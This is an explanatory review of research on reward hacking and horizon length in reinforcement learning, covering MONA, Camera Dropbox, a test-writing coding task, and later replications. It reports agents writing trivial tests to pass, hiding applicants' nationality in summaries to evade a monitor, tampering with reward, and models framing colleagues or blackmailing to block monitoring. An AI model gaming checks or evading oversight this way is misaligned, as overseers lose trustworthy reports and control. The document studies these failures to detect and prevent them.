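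In a podcast interview with MONA co-author David Lindner, Daniel Filan raised a related objection from the researcher Richard Ngo. An overseer who judges an action by imagining its outcome can miss what is bad about that outcome. Suppose an agent writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer correctly predicts that the book will sell well but doesn't realize that it will be propaganda. The overseer's approval then rewards the first step of a bad plan. Lindner agreed that such a policy could score best under MONA, but he thought training was unlikely to find it, because the early steps of a hack usually look odd to a person and so earn less approval than sensible ones.

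Filan concluded that the danger is greatest when the overseer can foresee a high reward but not how the agent would get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward gives the hack no extra approval, and one who understands the whole plan rejects it. Lindner thought such partial knowledge was rare in a single person but plausible in a prediction market, where some traders might spot the hack and bet on the high reward.

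MONA also prevents the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to experts and turned out to be brilliant. Filan doubted the example, since Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, whose hacks developers can still usually find and fix.

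### The Camera Dropbox experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested how reward hacking depends on the horizon in a simulated environment called Camera Dropbox. An agent moves around a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. The designers want it to push one box into the hole. A camera faces the hole along the bottom row and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each step.

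The agent hacks the reward by pushing a box into the camera's line of sight, which keeps the episode going after the first box enters the hole, and then pushing both boxes into the hole. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the step penalties total at most 0.5 points. A second box is therefore worth the extra time whenever the agent can get it into the hole before the episode ends.

The researchers built the approval from a second reward function that the agent never saw. It gives 1 point for the first box and takes away 1 point for each further box. They computed the best policy for this ideal reward and used that policy's value function as the approval. They could imitate a less reliable overseer by adding random noise of a chosen size.

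The researchers computed the agents' policies by value iteration, which works backward from the end using the known rules of the environment. It starts with a value of zero for every state, and each update extends the plan by one step, so M updates produce an agent with a horizon of M steps. They did this for every horizon from 1 to 50. Because value iteration finds the best plan without trial and error, the results show when hacking yields more reward, regardless of how easily an agent would discover it.

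For each horizon, the researchers recorded how often the agent failed the task, solved it as intended or hacked, across different starting positions. With accurate approval, the one-step agent behaved as intended, and hacking became more common as the horizon grew. With noisy approval, agents with short horizons often failed. Agents with somewhat longer horizons could plan as far as the reward for the first box, so they solved the task as intended, and still longer horizons led to hacking. These three ranges of horizon match the three ranges of the cutoff in the invented task.

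The agent needed a longer horizon to perform well when the approval was noisier. Even with heavy noise, the researchers could find a horizon at which the agent did well without hacking. But a trainer with an unreliable overseer has to use a longer horizon to get useful behavior, which leaves less room before hacking begins. The researchers could tell where hacking began only because they knew the ideal reward, and a trainer who knew that reward could train on it directly.

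Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but it still hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval (a standard deviation of 0.9 points, almost the reward for a box). This suggests that very bad advice about the future can be worse than none.

The researchers also made the hack harder by using four boxes that each blocked only part of the camera's view, so the agent needed one, two or three of them to cover it. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. They found the same overall pattern on larger grids, where the intended task and the hack both take longer.

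Farquhar and colleagues found similar results at the two extremes when they trained neural networks by trial and error. Using PPO and accurate approval, they trained ten agents with MONA and ten with ordinary reinforcement learning. The MONA agents learned to push in one box, while the ordinary agents learned to block the camera.

The researchers also started MONA training from an agent that always hacked. It unlearned the hack and learned the intended behavior in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. MONA can therefore remove a learned hack as well as steer a new agent away from discovering it. However, this test went from a long horizon to a short one, which is the reverse of a curriculum.

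The sweep over horizons was not a curriculum either, because the researchers computed a new policy from scratch for each horizon instead of continuing to train a short-horizon agent at a longer one. The results show that the best policy changes from honest work to hacking as the horizon grows, but not whether or how quickly an agent that had already learned to work honestly would change.

### The 2026 reproduction

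Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, went back to the published code and data. Heath reran the value-iteration version and calculated exact figures for the PPO comparison from the results that the original team had released:

| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA with accurate approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

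These figures come from the original runs, so they confirm the team's findings but do not show that new full-length runs would give the same result.

In new experiments, Heath replaced the accurate approval with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to be part of intended behavior and how likely it was to be part of a hack. The approval was the difference between the two estimates. Heath tried horizons of 1 and 4 steps, different amounts of data for the classifiers, and several ways of adjusting their probabilities.

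None of these agents returned to strong hacking, but most failed at the task. The best one, which had a horizon of one step, never hacked but behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking may only mean the agents had learned very little.

The training runs also lasted only 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. Longer training could have produced competent honest agents or brought the hacking back. Heath tested only two horizons, which are too few and too close together to locate a crossing point.

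Learned approval also requires someone to supply examples of hacks to train a classifier that recognizes them. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for cases in which the overseer can't recognize a hack, and Heath's work with classifiers doesn't test that case.

### From one step to two

The smallest possible extension is from one step to two. Farquhar and colleagues compared these horizons in Test-driven Development, the programming task described earlier, in which a language model first writes tests and then a program that must pass them. They trained ten Gemini 1.5 Flash agents with each horizon, using 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Each problem had 10 to 20 reliable tests that the agent never saw.

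On the first step, the agent wrote ten tests. A fixed copy of the same model graded each one, giving 1 point if both the input and the expected answer were right, 0.3 if only one was, and 0 otherwise. The reward on the second step was the share of the agent's tests that the program passed. The average grade from the first step counted one tenth as much as this reward. The agent also lost 0.002 points for each character of the program.

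With these numbers, the hack greatly increases the agent's total reward at a horizon of two steps. The grade for the tests is worth at most 0.1 points. If easy tests let the agent replace a program of 300 characters with one of 50, it gains 0.5 points from the shorter length and is also more likely to pass every test.

Both kinds of agent improved at first, making fewer obvious mistakes after 300 to 400 training steps. By then, the two-step agent's tests were already narrower. When a program had to capitalize the first and last letter of every word in a text, the two-step agent tested it only on single words and an empty text, while the one-step agent also tested it on whole sentences.

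After about 500 training steps, the two-step agent was hacking heavily. It typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it used the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in every test and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The one-step agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Later in training, the two-step agent settled on programs that always returned the same answer.

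The two-step agents scored higher on their own tests and lower on the hidden ones. A trainer who looked only at the reward would have concluded that the longer horizon worked better. The trainer could have detected the problem by measuring the hacking gap, which is the score on the checks used as reward minus the score on held-out checks.

This comparison is stronger evidence about learning than the Camera Dropbox sweep, because the agents had to discover the hack themselves. In the online discussion of the post *MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a member of the research team stresses that both kinds of agent received identical feedback. Their training differed only in whether later rewards were credited to earlier actions. Both also started from the same model, so the comparison is a fork. But no agent trained first with a one-step horizon and then with a two-step horizon, as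 a test of a curriculum would require.

Filan asked why the one-step agents didn't also write trivial tests, which are correct and easy to write. Lindner said that the model had no initial tendency to write them, and nothing in one-step training pushed it in that direction. Lindner added that the grader probably gave slightly better grades to thorough tests, even though its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone, so it is unknown how much each reason mattered.

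The two-step agents learned the hack even though they had the same grader and starting model as the one-step agents, so the grader and starting model alone can't explain why the one-step agents behaved well.

The experiment was also artificial in some ways. The researchers told the model in its prompt that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve much. Farquhar and colleagues believe this affected what the agents tried and learned. The penalty for long programs also made trivial tests more attractive. In the discussion of the post, the team says it had tried more realistic tasks, but training language models over many steps was too difficult at the time.

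### Hacks that do not follow the horizon

Single-step hacks are rewarded at every horizon. According to Lindner, the agents in Test-driven Development sometimes used the single-step hack described earlier, writing a program that only recognizes the test inputs, and did so more often with ordinary training than with MONA. The team used the penalty for long programs to discourage this hack, since a list of special cases takes many characters. The penalty helped prevent the single-step hack but made the two-step hack more advantageous.

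The number of steps in a hack also depends on what the designer counts as a step. If the agent had written its tests and its program in one response, with a single reward for both, the easy-tests hack would have taken a single step, and MONA would not have removed the incentive for it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. Lindner gives the example of an overseer who evaluates the agent's approach after an hour of work instead of a whole day. A ten-turn horizon that is safe for an agent that clicks one button per turn can therefore be risky for one that writes a whole program per turn.

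Farquhar and colleagues use a three-step problem to show that a longer horizon does not always produce more reward. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper of two paths and ends with 91 points. An agent that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path and ends with −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower path would have this effect, because the upper path has the higher total after one step, the lower total after two and a far higher total after three.

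For the same reason, a longer horizon can make a hack worth less than the honest route. Suppose that in the invented task, an audit 50 steps after the choice takes 2 points from an agent that hacked. The hack is then worth more than the honest route only when γ is between about 0.906 and 0.977. At γ = 0.99, the hack is worth 0.56 and the honest route 0.95. A trainer who saw hacking appear at γ = 0.95 might do better by raising γ than by lowering it, but only if the audit reliably catches the hack.

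Even with a cutoff, an agent may still find a longer hack. Farquhar and colleagues note that it can complete the early part by accident and then need fewer steps to finish. In the invented task with a cutoff of 13 steps, the agent chooses the honest route. But if a random action takes it one step down the other route, the final reward is 13 steps away, which is inside the cutoff, and the hack becomes the better choice even if the agent can turn back. Farquhar and colleagues consider accidental discovery much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks, because elaborate hacks are hard to find by chance.

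Agents can also fail to learn a multi-step hack that would earn more reward, as happened in an experiment that Farquhar and colleagues describe in an appendix. Two agents competed in a series of auctions. Each had a private limit on what an item was worth to it, and each had the higher limit in half of the auctions. By taking turns winning, they could have bought everything for almost nothing. The researchers expected ordinary training over the whole series to teach the agents to collude this way, and MONA, which trained on one auction at a time, to prevent it.

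Under ordinary training, the agents tried colluding. Some told each other their limits openly, and others signaled them through their opening bids, starting at 0.0001 when the limit was high and at 0.01 when it was low. Their rewards rose sharply during these attempts, but collusion never lasted, and the agents went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect that the much longer episodes and the simultaneous training of several agents made learning too difficult.

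## Whether behavior learned under a short horizon survives the extension

None of the experiments described so far trained an honest agent at a short horizon and then counted its hacks at a longer one. The available evidence comes from experiments that varied something else, such as the prompt, the kind of task or problem difficulty. How much their results apply to changes in horizon depends on why early training would have a lasting effect.

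### The argument that only the final horizon counts

The pessimistic argument has two premises:

1. The reward and the final horizon determine which policy is best, and in some tasks the best policy is a hack.
2. With enough training, the agent finds the best policy.

If both are true, the agent ends up hacking in those tasks no matter how honestly it behaved before the extension, so a horizon curriculum would only delay the hacking.

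Value iteration, the planning method behind the Camera Dropbox results, fits this argument exactly. Starting from values of zero, each sweep through the states adds one step to the horizon by the rule

V(s) ← the highest value of r(s, a) + V(s′) over all actions a

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. At the junction, where turning left pays 10 points at once and turning right pays 200 on the fifth step, the first four sweeps give 10 for left and 0 for right. The fifth gives 10 and 200. The rule uses only the values from the sweep before and takes no account of which action used to be best, so four sweeps in favor of turning left don't make the fifth any less likely to favor turning right.

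The same happens when the discount factor rises. If value iteration starts from accurate values for γ = 0.4 and continues at γ = 0.6, its estimate for the right turn is 7.68 points after the first sweep, then 11.52, 17.28 and finally the correct 25.92. The right turn has the highest estimate from the second sweep on. In general, each sweep shrinks the largest error in the values to at most γ times its previous size. At γ = 0.99, 459 sweeps reduce the largest error left by any earlier training to at most 1% of its original size.

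Value iteration updates every state, including those the agent would never visit, so enough training is guaranteed to find the best policy. A neural network that learns from its own attempts has no such guarantee.

### Training reinforces only what the agent tries

A hack has to occur before training can make it more common. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) trained a language model for 400 steps with 256 attempts per step, or about 100,000 attempts per run. If each step of a hack independently had a 1% chance of occurring, a two-step hack would occur once in 10,000 attempts on average, or about ten times in a run of that length. A three-step hack would occur once in a million attempts on average, so the model would have only about a 10% chance of trying it at all during the run.

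*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, reports runs in which the reward stayed the same and only the chance of trying a hack changed. The researchers trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on coding problems whose tests had known loopholes. In one set of runs, the models had learned about the loopholes from about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and research papers. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

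In another set of runs, which the team started by mistake, the models had read the same documents, but the prompt also described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them. All four models still learned to hack. The GPT-OSS models had therefore missed a hack that they could learn and that the reward favored, because they hadn't tried it often enough.

But some hacks are easy to find without help. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, on varied coding tasks without telling them about any loopholes. Both soon found some. In one environment, they had varied the tests so that no single hack would work on every problem, but both models found one that did. In another environment, made up of software repair tasks, GPT-OSS found a hack but Kimi never did. According to Yudelson and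 Ivanov, researchers at Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting their Claude models to discover hacks without hints or documents.

Enough training thus finds the best policy when the hack is close to what the agent already does, but it can fail to when the hack is more remote. The order of training might matter in game agents for the same reason. Berner and colleagues suspected that it did when the item Divine Rapier disrupted Rerun but not OpenAI Five.

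### How far early habits can protect

The optimistic argument is that training can reinforce a hack only if the agent tries it. If short-horizon training makes honest work so habitual that the agent never tries the hack after the horizon lengthens, the agent stays honest even though another policy would earn more reward.

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two ways to reduce hacking: steering the agent's exploration away from hacks, and removing the reward for hacks it does try. MONA does both, but they regard the change in incentives as the main reason it works. Switching to ordinary long-horizon training restores the reward for hacks, so any remaining protection would have to come from how the short stage changed the agent's exploration.

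A simple model shows how much that could be worth. Suppose the agent chooses between honest work and a hack, tries the hack with probability p, and would earn Δ more by hacking. Under the most basic method of adjusting probabilities according to reward, the average increase in p per update is proportional to

Δ × p² × (1 − p)²

One factor of p arises because the hack must occur before training can reinforce it. The other comes from how networks turn internal scores into probabilities. The same change in score moves a probability of 1% only about a tenth as much as a probability of 10%. Reducing p from 10% to 1% slows the hack's initial growth about 80-fold. The time before the hack becomes common is roughly proportional to 1/p, so a hack ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to spread.

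In this model the protection is temporary, but it can outlast the training run. It weakens if a longer horizon increases Δ. Exploration bonuses, which trainers often use to keep an agent's choices varied, also weaken it by keeping rare hacks from disappearing.

In Test-driven Development, Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that both one-step and two-step agents tried strategies involving the easy-tests hack. The one-step agents failed to learn it only because it gave them no extra reward. If the researchers had extended those agents' horizon to two steps, training would have had examples of the hack to reinforce.

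A trainer can also try to preserve early behavior directly with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's choices move away from those of a reference model, usually the one training started from. Golechha and colleagues tried no penalty and two penalty strengths, and all four models learned to hack in most of these settings. With the penalty, some hacked while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. The penalty may have preserved the appearance of the earlier behavior while the behavior itself changed.

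The effect of instructions was no more durable in Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment. Partway through training, they added a prompt that forbade reward hacking in the strongest terms. The model's hacking and its reward fell briefly, then rose again. In the transcripts the researchers read, the model never mentioned the prompt. But it had already learned to hack before they added the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about an agent that has only ever worked honestly.

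### Loan Application

The Loan Application experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows in more detail how a habit from before training affects the search for a hack. A Gemini 1.5 Flash agent handles an invented loan application in two steps. It first writes a summary that should leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application based only on the summary. A separate copy of the model reads each summary and penalizes the agent if it mentions or hints at nationality.

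The agent earns 1 point for a decision that matches the label in the data and loses 1 point otherwise. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the label, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it in only 70% of cases. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, while one that passes nationality from the first step to the second can average 1.

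The MONA agents finished with scores near 0.4. The agents trained over both steps scored higher, even though the monitor almost never penalized either group. The two-step agents had learned to hide the nationality in the wording of their summaries. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in the test applications and kept the labels the same. The two-step agents' scores fell sharply, and the MONA agents' scores did not change. Each group consisted of five runs.

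In one version, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality. Stating it openly would have raised the reward for the summary and made the decision easy, but the two-step agents still hid it. The team thinks the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before reinforcement learning, and that this tendency shaped what it explored.

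This is good evidence that a habit can outlast training that rewards the opposite. But the habit only kept the agent from naming nationality. The agent still based its decisions on nationality, and its reluctance to say so made the hack harder to see. An agent that has learned honest conduct at a short horizon could similarly keep the visible part of that conduct and hack in some other way.

The hack also changed during training. To find out how much it depended on cooperation between the two steps, the researchers gave the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model and calculated

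(agent's reward − untrained copy's reward) / agent's reward

This figure was low early in two-step training. The summaries already led an untrained reader toward the rewarded decision, so the hack required little skill on the second step. The figure then rose close to the MONA agents' level of about 50%. By then, the two-step agent could recover the hidden nationality from its own summaries better than an outside reader could.

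The MONA agents reached about 50% by writing neutral summaries and then learning a better decision rule, so a high figure does not by itself indicate hacking. Only the test with changed nationalities distinguishes this from hacking.

The agent could learn the coordinated hack gradually, because a simpler version already earned extra reward and training could improve on it. Early habits protect less against this kind of hack, since a small departure from honest work is enough for the agent to start learning it. They should protect better when a hack earns no extra reward until every step is in place, as with the blocked camera in Camera Dropbox. Even there, ordinary agents starting from scratch found the hack.

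If approval depends on results, an agent could learn part of a coordinated hack before the trainer extends its horizon. When Farquhar and colleagues had an untrained copy of the model make the loan decision and used its result as the approval for the summary, MONA agents also learned to encode nationality in the summary's wording. If the trainer then extended the horizon to two steps, these agents would already have learned half of the hack.

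### Easier problems, fewer hacks

A model may keep solving problems honestly for longer when its honest attempts often succeed. Wong and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B on coding problems. The model could get full reward without solving a problem by replacing the function that ran the tests with its own. The researchers did not tell it about this loophole. They counted a run as hacking if hacks came to outnumber correct solutions or if the model's answers broke down altogether.

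The two training sets, one hard and one easy, had 992 problems each. On the hard set, the model's average success rate before training was 20%, and all ten runs ended up hacking. On the easy set, the starting rate was 49%, and six of ten runs ended up hacking. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easy problems. If difficulty made no difference, the four runs that didn't hack would all fall in the easy group only about 4% of the time. Ten runs per group is a small sample, but runs with monitors that penalized hacking showed the same trend.

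Wong and colleagues suggest that more correct solutions give training an alternative to the hack. The arithmetic of GRPO, the method they used, supports this. If a share q of the attempts in a group earns full reward and the rest earn the same lower reward, each successful attempt has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q). In a group of 16 that includes one hack, the result is:

| Honest successes | Hacks | Advantage of the hack |
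|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.87 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 7 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.58 |

Training reinforces a hack most strongly when every honest attempt fails. As honest attempts succeed more often, training reinforces those solutions too, and the hack gets less reinforcement.

Hacking still earned more reward on average at the start of training on the easy set. A successful hack earned 3.5 points, while an honest attempt, with a 49% chance of success, averaged about 2. Yet doubling training from 400 to 800 steps did not significantly raise the rate of hacking. This is the clearest evidence against the claim that enough training always leads to hacking, at least over the length of a normal run.

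Wong and colleagues did not then move the honest agents to harder problems, which would have been the closest equivalent to extending the horizon. Honest attempts would have failed more often, and any accidental hack would have stood out more. Golechha and colleagues got more consistent hacking when they switched to harder coding problems, which Claude Sonnet 4.5, a strong model, solved only about 5% of the time. But they trained new runs on these problems instead of carrying over agents that had succeeded on easier ones.

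Longer tasks lower the success rate too. In the experiment with chained math problems by Motwani and colleagues, the untrained model solved 82.8% of single problems but only 35.1% of chains of two. If the same shares of a group's attempts earned full reward, a successful hack would receive an advantage of about 0.46 on single problems and 1.36 on chains of two. An extension can therefore triple the reinforcement of a hack without changing the hack or its reward, because solving the task honestly has become harder.

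### When hacks learned early spread

Early training can also do harm. An agent may learn single-step hacks before the extension and then apply the same approach to new situations.

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues looked for this kind of spread in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) by training language models on a sequence of tasks with increasingly serious opportunities to game the reward. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models went from simple gaming to tampering directly with their own reward. This happened in less than 1% of cases, but retraining did not remove it.

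Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of dangerous AI behavior, judging whether each test measured what it claimed to, covered the whole behavior, and produced results that applied outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence on reward hacking as "weakly plausible", their term for positive findings with significant limitations, because the rates were low and the settings were artificial.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Emergent misalignment is broad misconduct that develops from training on a narrow behavior. According to Golechha and colleagues, the team told models about hacks, either in synthetic documents or in the prompt, trained them on coding tasks where the hacks worked, and then tested them in unrelated situations. Yudelson and Ivanov write that the models showed strong,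 consistent misalignment across all the tests, and that they engaged in sabotage and cooperated with malicious users.

Replications with open models have given mixed results. Golechha and colleagues used versions of the same six tests. The table shows how often the Olmo models misbehaved after learning about hacks from documents and then hacking in training. In one test, the model can invent a rule violation by a human colleague to expand its own role. In another, it can use blackmail to block a new system that would monitor it.

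| Model and run | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

In the first run, framing a colleague accounts for nearly 11 of the 12.8 points, so the average is a misleading measure of general misconduct. The team also trained models in the same environments with the loopholes closed. The larger Olmo model was significantly more misaligned than these models, while the increase for the smaller one was less certain.

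Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a more regular pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so correct solutions failed and the model had to hack to earn reward. Misalignment rose as the model began to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. With inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt describes hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to hack, but misalignment stayed about as low as in the runs without hacking.

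Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same protection in advance. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a way to help developers find weaknesses. The model appeared to accept this view. It defended hacking in debates, applied the idea to related questions and judged its own hacks more favorably. But after reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its four runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, while the five runs without the documents scored 0.25 to 0.36.

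In a further experiment, models were first trained on documents linking reward hacking with particular ethical opinions, and they adopted those opinions when they later learned to hack. Earlier training could therefore add a lasting new association, but it failed to override the existing one between hacking and misconduct. Using a short-horizon stage to instill good conduct carries the same risk, since the agent can pass every behavioral test before the extension and still respond badly to the training that follows.

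Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no broader misalignment. Their models attempted more hacks than before in environments they had not trained on, including a chess task, but their scores on the six tests stayed near zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitor test both before and after training. Both models did develop emergent misalignment after supervised training on examples of bad conduct. The researchers suggest that practice on many different hacks may teach a model separate tricks, while practice on a few may teach it that it is the kind of system that cheats. They say they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results.

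In new environments, their models also often stopped after trying the first exploit they came up with, even when further searching would have led to a better one. An agent like this would probably carry single-step tricks into longer episodes but would be less likely to work out a multi-step hack.

How hacking spreads also differs between models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. After fine-tuning on some of these exploits, GPT-OSS models used the others more often whether or not they were prompted to hack, while Qwen models did so only when prompted to.

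In all of these studies, the later stage or test used a different kind of task but the same horizon. They show that hacks can spread to new situations, but not whether single-step hacks develop into multi-step ones when the horizon is lengthened.

### Short-sighted training and short-sighted agents

An agent might also start hacking before any extension. Richard Ngo's *Arguments against myopic training* (2020) questioned whether short-horizon training is as valuable as it seems. Farquhar and colleagues describe his concern as the risk that a model learns to optimize for its own goals during a task, even though training gives its early steps no credit for later results. They also cite him for the related point that if developers succeed in giving a model a lasting character, the model may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning does not directly encourage.

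MONA removes only the incentives that come from training, which Farquhar and colleagues accept as a limit. Under a one-step horizon, a language model could still write easy tests to set up an easy pass later, because it picked up that idea from text.

Whether short-horizon training removes such a tendency depends on the reward for each step. The Camera Dropbox agent that regularly hacked at the start of MONA training unlearned the hack because other moves earned higher approval. If the first step of the hack had earned as much as an honest first step, training would not have discouraged the hack. This could easily happen under a low discount factor without an overseer, when most steps earn the same reward of zero.

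Some evidence suggests that models can acquire bad tendencies outside reinforcement learning. In the study by Golechha and colleagues, training on documents about hacks raised the misalignment scores of two of the four models before reinforcement learning began. But those tests measured misconduct in invented situations, not multi-step hacking under a short horizon.

Ngo's objection also weakens the optimistic argument, because early habits protect an agent only if the hack has become rare before the extension. An agent that already carries out a multi-step hack occasionally, for reasons unrelated to its reward, does not need to discover it. Once the horizon is long enough for the hack to increase the agent's return, training can reinforce it from the first attempt.

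## How to check each extension and when to stop

A trainer can judge an extension by continuing training from the same saved model with and without it. Berner and colleagues did this with OpenAI Five, but here the trainer counts hacks as well as wins. The procedure below combines parts used in several studies, none of which prescribes the whole.

1. List the known hacks and use the crossing-point calculation to estimate the horizon at which each starts to pay more than honest work.
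2. Save the model and its training settings.
3. Fork it. Train some copies at the old horizon and others at the new one, with equal compute and several random seeds.
4. Test every copy on the same tasks under the same turn cap. Compare their success on held-out checks and their hacking gaps (rewarded score minus held-out score).
5. Continue at the new horizon if held-out success rises and the gap does not. Hold at the old horizon if the result is unclear. Return to the saved model if the gap grows without a gain in held-out success.

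The copies at the old horizon are needed because hacking can begin without an extension. Wong and colleagues saw it take over all ten runs on hard problems at a constant horizon. A trainer who only compared the model before and after an extension might blame the longer horizon for a hack that would have spread anyway.

Shortening the horizon again in the same run removes the incentive for a long hack. Unlike returning to the saved model, though, it keeps whatever the model has learned since the extension, including any hacks that still earn reward at the shorter horizon.

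### A worked case

Suppose an agent writes tests, which a reviewer has to approve, and then a small program. It earns 1 point if the program passes the approved tests. Honest work takes about 9 turns. The trainer knows of one multi-step hack, in which the agent gets thorough tests approved, asks to replace them with easier ones and then submits a poor program. The hack takes 14 turns, so the agent cannot finish it under the current cap of 10. The trainer wants to raise the cap to 20.

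The trainer saves the model and trains three copies under each cap, giving each copy 81,000 turns. That is enough for 9,000 episodes under the old cap, at 9 turns each, and about 5,800 under the new one, at an average of 14 turns. The trainer then gives every copy the same 400 new tasks with a cap of 20 turns and runs held-out tests on the finished programs. The table shows averages over the copies.

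| Model | Passes rewarded tests | Passes held-out tests | Hacking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved model | 62% | 58% | 4 points |
| Continued at 10 turns | 66% | 61% | 5 points |
| Extended to 20 turns | 81% | 60% | 21 points |

The extension raised the reward by 15 points over the control but showed no gain on the held-out tests. For one copy tested on 400 tasks, a pass rate near 60% has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/400), or about 2.4 points. The one-point difference on the held-out tests is therefore well within the noise, but the 16-point difference in the gap between reward and held-out pass rate is far too large to be noise. The saved model's 4-point gap may only mean that the held-out tests are stricter, so the extension should be judged by how much the gap grows compared with the control.

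The averages don't show how much the seeds differ. The three extended copies have gaps of 5, 26 and 32 points, so someone who had trained only the first copy would have approved the extension. In the easy-problem runs by Wong and colleagues, six of ten seeds ended up hacking. At that rate, checking one copy would miss the problem 40% of the time, and checking three would miss it about 6% of the time.

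The trainer should next read the episodes where a program passed the rewarded tests but failed the held-out ones. If most of these episodes contain the request for easier tests, the known hack explains the gap. If the agent kept its thorough tests and its programs fail in ways those tests did not cover, the agent may need better training in testing. Raising the cap to 13 first would have helped separate these cases. The known hack cannot finish in 13 turns, so a larger gap at that cap would point to something not on the list.

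With these results, the trainer returns to the saved model. The decision would be harder if the extended copies had passed 70% of the held-out tests, with a gap of 11 points, because the agent would then have learned both useful work and the hack from the longer horizon. The reasonable choice would be to hold, fix the reward and repeat the fork, since further training at the new horizon would keep reinforcing both.

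A copy that shows no hacks in 400 test episodes could still have a true hacking rate as high as 3/400, or 0.75%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, another 5,800 training episodes would contain about 43 hacks for training to reinforce. If the copies are matched on compute, those with longer episodes also get fewer attempts and so fewer chances to find a hack. A trainer with enough compute should keep one long-horizon copy running until it has had as many episodes as the control.

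### Why the reward curve cannot settle it

In the worked case, the trainer would see a reward of 81% whether the agent solved 81% of the tasks honestly or solved 60% honestly and hacked another 21%, because the reward curve shows only the total. The reward can even rise while honest success falls, if hacking increases by more.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models earned high observed reward but did poorly on hidden safety objectives in tasks modeled on the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments for unsafe behavior. This gap appeared before any training on the tasks, and reinforcement learning did not correct it.

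An extension can also move the curve for reasons unrelated to the model's behavior. A higher discount factor gives the same stream of rewards a larger discounted return. A higher turn cap lets even an unchanged model finish more tasks, as it did for Tai and colleagues' agent, so all the copies have to take the test under the same cap. A falling curve doesn't rule out a hack, because outdated value estimates can lower the reward for a while as the hack begins to spread.

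A trainer can plot an independent score beside the reward throughout training. *ViCo* (2026) reports such a check on a model that writes code to reproduce charts. The researchers trained the model for 2,000 steps, twice the usual number, and had GPT-4o score the charts from saved versions. The reward and GPT-4o's score rose together, except that GPT-4o's score dipped from 3.6 to 3.5 after step 1,500. The researchers call this a longer "training horizon", but they mean more updates, so the result concerns a different kind of extension from the ones discussed here. They also had no control copies, so they could not have traced a divergence between the two scores to a particular change.

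### What a planted hack can test

To make the check more sensitive, a trainer can plant a hack that needs, say, 15 turns and count how often the agent uses it after the extension. The trainer knows when this hack starts to increase the agent's return and can detect its use automatically.

In one experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), language models played ten games of Wordle in a row, remembering earlier games, in an environment with a planted loophole. Three models hacked, often only after several games, including losses, and after their first hack they almost always hacked again. A test that ended after one or two games would therefore have underestimated the hacking. Test episodes need to be long enough for the agent to discover a hack as well as carry it out.

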